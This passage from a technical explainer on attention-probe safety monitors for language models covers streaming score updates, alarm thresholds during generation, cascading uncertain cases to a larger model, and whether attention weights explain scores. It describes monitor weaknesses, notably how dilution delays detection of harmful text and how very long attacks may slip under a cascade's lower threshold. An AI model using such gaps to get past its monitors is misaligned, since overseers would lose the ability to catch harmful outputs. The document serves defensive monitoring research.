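At "laughing", the maximum rises by 2, so we multiply both old totals by e^(−2) ≈ 0.135. Adding the new word's terms makes the first total 2 × 0.135 + 1 = 1.271 and the second 3 × 0.135 − 1 = −0.594. Computing the softmax over all three words at once gives the same score.

Kramár and colleagues instead store f_n and the logarithm of Z_n. This also prevents overflow, but takes two numbers per head rather than three. An eight-head probe then needs 16 numbers, however long the text is, while storing the activations would take 8,192 numbers for every token.

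### Which probes can be updated this way

The running update works because the query vector q is fixed. A token's query score depends only on that token's activation, so it doesn't change as later tokens arrive. If q depended on the average activation of the text, as in SimPool, each new token would change q and therefore every earlier query score. The probe would have to keep the earlier activations and rescore them.

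Kramár and colleagues add that the argument fails for probes with several layers of attention pooling. The self-attention version that Meyoyan and Del Corro tested is an example. Each new token has its own query, which the probe must compare with stored information about every other token.

Their simpler gate also pools twice, but the second step combines layers instead of tokens. Both steps use fixed queries, so a running version is possible. It would need the normaliser and two running averages for each layer, one for the query score and one for the value score.

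Other pooling rules need different information:

| Rule | What the probe stores |
|---|---|
| Mean | The sum of the value scores and the number of tokens |
| MultiMax | The highest value score for each head |
| Max of an exponential moving average | The current average and the highest so far |
| Attention within ten-token windows | The last ten query and value scores for each head, and the highest window result so far |

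With ten heads, the windowed probe stores about 200 recent scores. Recomputing each window from them takes about 100 weighted terms per token, which is little computation compared with running the network that produces the scores.

### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

The running update gives a score after every token, so a monitor could stop a harmful reply before the model finishes it. But the score can fall again after an alarm. In the example above, p reaches 0.82 at "collapsed" and drops to 0.39 at "laughing", so with a threshold of 0.5, a monitor that acts immediately raises a false alarm that it would avoid by waiting for the end.

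If monitoring stops at the first alarm, the highest partial score decides the outcome. A threshold set on finished texts can therefore produce too many false alarms. The finished four-word sentence scores −0.52, but its highest partial score is 1.5. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a safe sequence as a false alarm if any step triggers an alarm, and calibrates the threshold to control that rate.

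Scores are especially unreliable at the start of a text. The first token initially has an attention weight of 1 regardless of its query score, so its value score alone determines the result. A monitor could wait for a minimum number of tokens, but that delays early alarms.

Later in a reply, dilution causes the opposite problem by delaying detection. Suppose a reply starts harmless and then turns harmful. Each harmless token has a value score of −2, while each harmful one has a value score of 10 and a query score 3 higher than the harmless tokens. It takes 10 harmful tokens to bring the probe's score above zero if they follow 1,000 harmless ones, and 100 if they follow 10,000. By then, the user may have read the harmful part.

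Training on complete replies makes early detection harder. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) found that text classifiers trained this way did clearly worse on partial replies. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns of the same weakness in monitors trained only on labels at the final token, and adds labels at random positions in each reply.

If every partial text is trained on the label of the full text, the same harmless opening can be labeled harmful in one example and harmless in another. Anthropic's softmax weighting reduces this conflict. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids it by training a monitor to predict how harmful the likely continuations will be.

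In *SentGuard* (2026), training on partial replies raised the share of unsafe replies detected at the first sentence from 54% to 83% on one test set. On another, that share rose only from 50% to 55%, but detection by the second sentence rose from 67% to 90%. These results come from a different kind of monitor, so the gain for an attention probe could differ.

Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts and did not study stopping a reply partway through. Good AUROC on finished texts is weak evidence that a probe would work well for that. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work on AI agents in which monitors that ranked cases well did not necessarily give useful first alarms at low false alarm rates.

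### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

A probe takes so little compute that a developer can run it on every text and run a larger model only when the probe is uncertain. If the larger model reads a fraction k of the texts, and those texts are of average length, the total compute is about k times what the larger model would need to read them all.

McKenzie and colleagues ranked the texts by probe score and sent those closest to the median to a language model. They averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for these texts and kept the probe's score for the rest. They chose texts near the median score instead of near 0.5 because the probes were not well calibrated and mostly underestimated the stakes.

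Sending only some of the texts to the language model usually gave the same AUROC as using the language model alone, with a half to a third of the compute. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, sending 40% of the texts worked as well as sending all of them. Alone, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B did worse than the probe, but it still improved the combined result, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. A prompted Gemma-3-1B made the result much worse, and no combination beat the best score of a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

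McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection rule for deployment. Half of their test texts were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between the two classes. In ordinary traffic, dangerous requests are rare, so the median text is clearly harmless. They suggest a first filter could instead accept a false positive rate of 20% to 40%. The larger model would then read at least a fifth of the harmless traffic, which limits the saving to about a factor of five.

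Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one, and Gemini classifies the rest. To set the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Gemini, then gradually assign the lowest and highest scores to the probe. At each step, they extend the probe's range at whichever end adds the least error per Gemini call avoided.

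The windowed attention probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain gave a lower error than either model alone. Choosing that 8% at random would have given an expected error of about 2.59%, so the improvement depends on the probe being uncertain about prompts that Flash is more likely to classify correctly.

They also report beating Flash alone at about 2% of its cost. That is lower than you would expect if 8% of calls go to Flash, and one of their appendices puts that share at about 3%. The lower cost could come from a different pair of thresholds or from shorter prompts being sent to Flash.

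The size of the improvement is uncertain because the 95% intervals are wide and most of them overlap. The probe's interval accounts only for the choice of seed, and Flash's only for the limited number of test prompts. Kramár and colleagues also drew the cost curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which may make the best point look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

A second stage can correct only the cases it receives. The very long attacks that a plain attention probe misses through dilution would probably score below the lower threshold, so they would never be sent to the larger model.

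## Do the attention weights explain the score?

The attention weights only partly explain the score. They show how much each token counts, but not whether it counts for or against the label. A token's activation can also reflect any word before it. To find out why a probe flagged a text, a user also needs the value scores, and sometimes a second run of the language model.

### Each token's share

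Before the sigmoid, the score of a single-head probe is a_1·u_1 + … + a_n·u_n + b, so token j contributes exactly a_j·u_j. The score also splits exactly by token in probes that transform each token separately before the heads, like the one at Google DeepMind, but not in probes that feed the pooled average into a non-linear network.

A token's attention weight can be misleading on its own, because the token's contribution to the score is its weight times its value score. A token with 70% of the weight and a value score of 0.1 contributes only 0.07, while a token with 5% of the weight and a value score of 20 contributes 1. Weights are also always positive, so a heat map of them doesn't distinguish evidence for the label from evidence against it.

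In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) describe a classifier very similar to an attention probe. Its query is in effect fixed, because it comes from a marker that is the same in every text, but the classifier works on word embeddings instead of a language model's activations. They used it to classify the sentiment of a text containing the words "popular" and "questionable". The attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, whether the researchers averaged them over heads or took the highest weight from any head. None of the five other methods they tried ranked it first. All the methods treated "questionable" as important, but only two, neither of which used the weights alone, showed that it counted against a positive classification.

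Shares have a zero point that is partly a matter of convention. Because the weights add up to one, the bias can go inside the sum:

f + b = a_1·(u_1 + b) + … + a_n·(u_n + b)

With a bias of b = 2, a token with a value score of −1 has a negative share if the bias stays separate and a positive share if the bias is added to each value score. Standardising the activations has a similar effect because it moves a constant from the value scores into the bias. Two probes can therefore match on every text's score but differ in the shares they give its tokens.

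### What happens without the token

A token's share is not the amount by which the score would change without it. If a user removes token k from the pooling, the softmax divides its weight among the other tokens in proportion to their own weights. The new weighted average is (f − a_k·u_k)/(1 − a_k), so the score changes by

a_k·(f − u_k)/(1 − a_k)

This doesn't depend on where the bias goes. The table applies the formula to "Grandpa collapsed laughing again", which has a score of −0.52.

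| Token removed | Weight | Share | Score without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandpa | 0.096 | −0.096 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| collapsed | 0.096 | +0.385 | −1.00 | −0.48 |
| laughing | 0.711 | −0.711 | +0.67 | +1.19 |
| again | 0.096 | −0.096 | −0.47 | +0.05 |

Removing "laughing" raises the score by 1.19, much more than its share of −0.71 would suggest, because the weight of "collapsed" rises from 10% to 33%. A token with a share of zero can still affect the score. If "laughing" had a value score of 0, the sentence would score 0.19, and removing the word would raise it to 0.67.

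Removing a token with a positive share can also raise the score. Suppose a text has two equally weighted tokens with value scores of 6 and 2. The second has a share of +1, but removing it raises the score from 4 to 6.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied LIME, which replaces random words with an "unknown" token and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For their classifier, LIME's coefficient for a word is roughly the word's weight times its value, minus the same product for the replacement token, up to a constant factor. They consider it an advantage that a word's weight stops mattering when its value is zero. But the derivation assumes a long text in which no token has a large weight, so it doesn't cover a token like "laughing", which matters mainly because it takes weight from the others.

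### The fewest tokens behind an alarm

For a single-head probe, a user can find the smallest set of tokens whose removal from the pooling would cancel an alarm. Let t be the score at the threshold, which is 0 for a threshold of p = 0.5. Removing tokens rescales the remaining weights by a positive number, so the probe keeps flagging the text for as long as the sum of

a_j·(u_j + b − t)

over the remaining tokens is positive. Removing the tokens with the largest values of this quantity first therefore cancels the alarm in the fewest steps. It also gives shares a natural zero point, because these terms add up to the score's distance above the threshold.

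Ranking tokens by weight can give a much worse answer. Suppose that three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and value scores of 0.2, −1 and 4, with b = t = 0. The text scores 0.6. Removing the token with the most weight and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 raises the score to 1. Doing the same with the token with the least weight lowers the score to −0.25, so the probe no longer flags the text.

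Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found the same weakness in trained text classifiers with five or ten classes. They set attention weights to zero one at a time, rescaled the rest and counted how many removals it took to change the decision. They compared removing weights in order of size with removing them in order of the decision's gradient with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight ranking did. In a linear probe, that gradient is proportional to the value score u_j. Ranking by the gradient times the weight, which corresponds to a_j·u_j in a probe, often took slightly fewer removals still.

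With several heads, each head rescales its weights separately, so the shortcut no longer guarantees the smallest set. Averaging the weights over heads is worse, because heads can cancel one another. If two heads each give a word 80% of their weight but have value scores of +5 and −5 for it, the word's average weight is 80% but its total share is zero. It is better to add up the shares from all heads, and to calculate the effect of a removal for each head before summing.

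### What published readings show

McKenzie and colleagues plot the query and value scores of every token in two texts. In a text about laundering money, "money" and "launder" have the highest value scores and also high query scores, so the probe classifies the text as high-stakes. For the other text, the jammer example described earlier, a plot of the attention weights alone would show "research" and "purposes" as the important words, but not that "jammer" had a high value score and little weight. The plots show query scores rather than attention weights, so they understate the differences in weight between tokens.

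In the test with the emergency exit doors, deleting the word "emergency" changed the verdict, so that word caused the false alarm. The test doesn't show which tokens raised the score, because deleting a word also changes the activations of every later token. The effect could come from "emergency" itself, from "exit" and "doors", or from both. Removing only "emergency" from the pooling, with the text unchanged, would separate these possibilities.

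The two kinds of score can also help to explain other failures. McKenzie and colleagues found that humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes prompt, and they suggest that the language model may have misread the user's intent. If so, the dangerous words should have lower value scores than in a serious version of the prompt. If those scores are unchanged and the weight has moved to the joke, the query vector is responsible. A joke that comes after the dangerous words cannot change their activations, so the drop must come from the shift in weight or from low value scores at the joke itself. The same comparison would work for phrases like "minor wound", which sometimes caused the probe to make errors on high-stakes situations.

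EleutherAI examined the texts that most strongly activated its single-head probes and described the attention patterns as "sometimes illuminating". On Bias in Bios, a set of biographies, the probe attended to gender-related words. The dataset has labels for both occupation and gender, and EleutherAI's blog post doesn't specify which the probe was predicting. This pattern is expected if the probe was predicting gender, but if it was predicting occupation, it may have been using gender as a shortcut. In that case, the value scores for each occupation would show whether "she" counted towards "nurse" and against "surgeon".

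EleutherAI's probes also have a position bias, so a token can get a high weight just because of where it is. Comparing the content term q·x_j with the position term m·j shows how much each contributes to the query score.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions in 2019, when many text classifiers combined an attention layer with a recurrent network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed that for attention weights to count as an explanation, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

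They tested the first requirement by measuring the rank correlation between the weights and gradients, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On seven binary classification datasets, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks that read the text in both directions before applying attention. For simple networks that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the disagreement, because its state at each word can depend on every other word in the text.

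To test the second requirement, the researchers kept the trained network and searched for different attention weights that gave almost the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". When the researchers moved the emphasis to "was", the network still gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes was an exception, because changing the weights usually changed a positive prediction. They think this happens because a few words in those notes are very strong evidence.

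In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the network could not have produced the alternative weights. Its attention layer computes the weights from the text, while Jain and Wallace chose new ones separately for each text. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

To make the test fairer, they trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using weights as different as possible. This also partly worked. On film reviews, one such network had very different weights from the original but a similar F1 score (0.906, compared with 0.902). So the second requirement can fail even when a trained network produces the alternative weights.

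### Which objections apply to a probe

The objection about alternative weights applies to attention probes too. In "Grandpa collapsed laughing again", three words have a value score of −1 and share 90% of the weight. Dividing that 90% differently among them would give the same score, so "Grandpa" could have the weight that "laughing" has now. The score does determine that "collapsed" has only 10% of the weight. The high weight of "laughing" accurately describes what this probe computed, but other weights could have produced the same result.

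Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also applies, because a probe must use the same q for every text. This restricts the probe less when there is less data. If the token activations are linearly independent, a query vector with 8,192 entries can assign any query scores to the tokens of about 140 texts of 58 tokens each. It can't do this for 8,000 such texts, because they have far more tokens than the vector has entries. Weights from a probe trained on a small dataset therefore deserve less trust, even if the probe classifies that dataset perfectly. However, a probe has less room for alternative weights than Wiegreffe and Pinter's models did, because its language model is frozen. They could retrain the whole network, including the part that spreads information between words.

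The weak agreement with other measures of importance is not a serious problem if the question is about activations. With the weights held fixed, as Jain and Wallace held them, multiplying the gradient by the activation gives exactly a_k·u_k for a linear probe. If the weights can change too, the gradient of the score with respect to activation x_k is

a_k·(v + (u_k − f)·q)

Lopardo and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for their classifier. The first term is the effect through the token's value score, and the second is the effect through its attention weight. The user knows v and q, so they can compute both terms instead of guessing them from a heat map.

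*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention weights to measure the importance of input tokens, since other methods exist for that purpose. In a linear probe, shares and removal effects measure the importance of each activation exactly. But the objection fully applies when users want to know which words mattered, as most do.

A language model mixes information between words at every layer before the probe, so the activation at "doors" can contain the fact that the doors are an emergency exit. Serrano and Smith found that this kind of mixing greatly affects how many tokens they had to remove before a model's decision changed. They often had to remove a large fraction when a recurrent network processed the whole text first, fewer when each word's representation depended only on its close neighbours, and fewer still when there was no mixing. Attention weights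 were also a better guide to importance in the models without mixing.

The cause of a large attention weight is easier to locate in a model that generates text than in the recurrent networks in those studies, because information flows only forwards. If "doors" has a large share of the attention, the cause must be "doors" or something before it.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) investigates another possible cause. Text classifiers have no training objective for individual words, so the network's state at a word doesn't have to represent that word. A generative language model has an objective at every token, but that objective is to predict the next token. Its activation at "emergency" may therefore contain a lot of information about the likely next word, "exit", and less about "emergency" than a user would assume.

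### Checks a user can run

The first check is to train the probe with several seeds and compare the results on the same texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this with eight networks per dataset. The weights hardly changed on short film-review sentences, but they varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. Some variation is harmless, because training in the three-word case above does not favor one word over another. Comparing the effects of removing each token is better, because it shows whether the variation matters for the score. With several heads, it helps to add up the effects over all heads before comparing runs, because head 1 in one run may correspond to head 3 in another.

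Agreement between seeds shows that training reliably finds the same solution, but that solution may still be a poor one. For example, the probe trained from each seed could learn to detect the full stop at the end of AI-written texts.

The second check is to delete a word in two ways. The user first removes all of the word's tokens from the pooling and recomputes the score with the formula alone, then deletes the word from the text and reruns the language model. If the first deletion lowers the score by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 1.5, the remaining 1.3 of the drop comes from changes to later activations.

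A deletion can also make a sentence ungrammatical, which may change the score for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. Replacing "emergency" with "side" avoids this, but the result then depends on the replacement. Deleting other words at random gives a baseline. In Serrano and Smith's tests of networks that weighted whole sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight left the decision unchanged in at least 84% of texts on each of four datasets. Removing that sentence still changed the decision much more often than removing a random one did. Deleting a passage may have little effect even when the passage is relevant, because other passages may contain the same evidence.

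The third check is to replace the learned weights with equal ones. Doing this in the trained probe, with v unchanged, shows whether its scores depend on the weights. In the four-token sentence, the score rises from −0.52 to 0.25, so the verdict depends on the weights. Training a new mean probe instead tests whether the task needs learned weights at all. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with equal weights, F1 fell by 0.07 on the diabetes notes but by less than 0.01 on three of the six datasets. They conclude that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." A probe's heat map may therefore reveal little about the task, even if it accurately describes how that probe reached its score.

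Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights fall on informative words. They put the weights into a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent network, but only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to produce different ones. A probe's user could run a similar test by using the probe's attention weights to average the language model's input embeddings, which contain no context, and training a linear classifier on the result. If this classifier does no better than one trained with equal weights, the probe is probably attending to positions where the language model has gathered information, rather than to the words that information came from.
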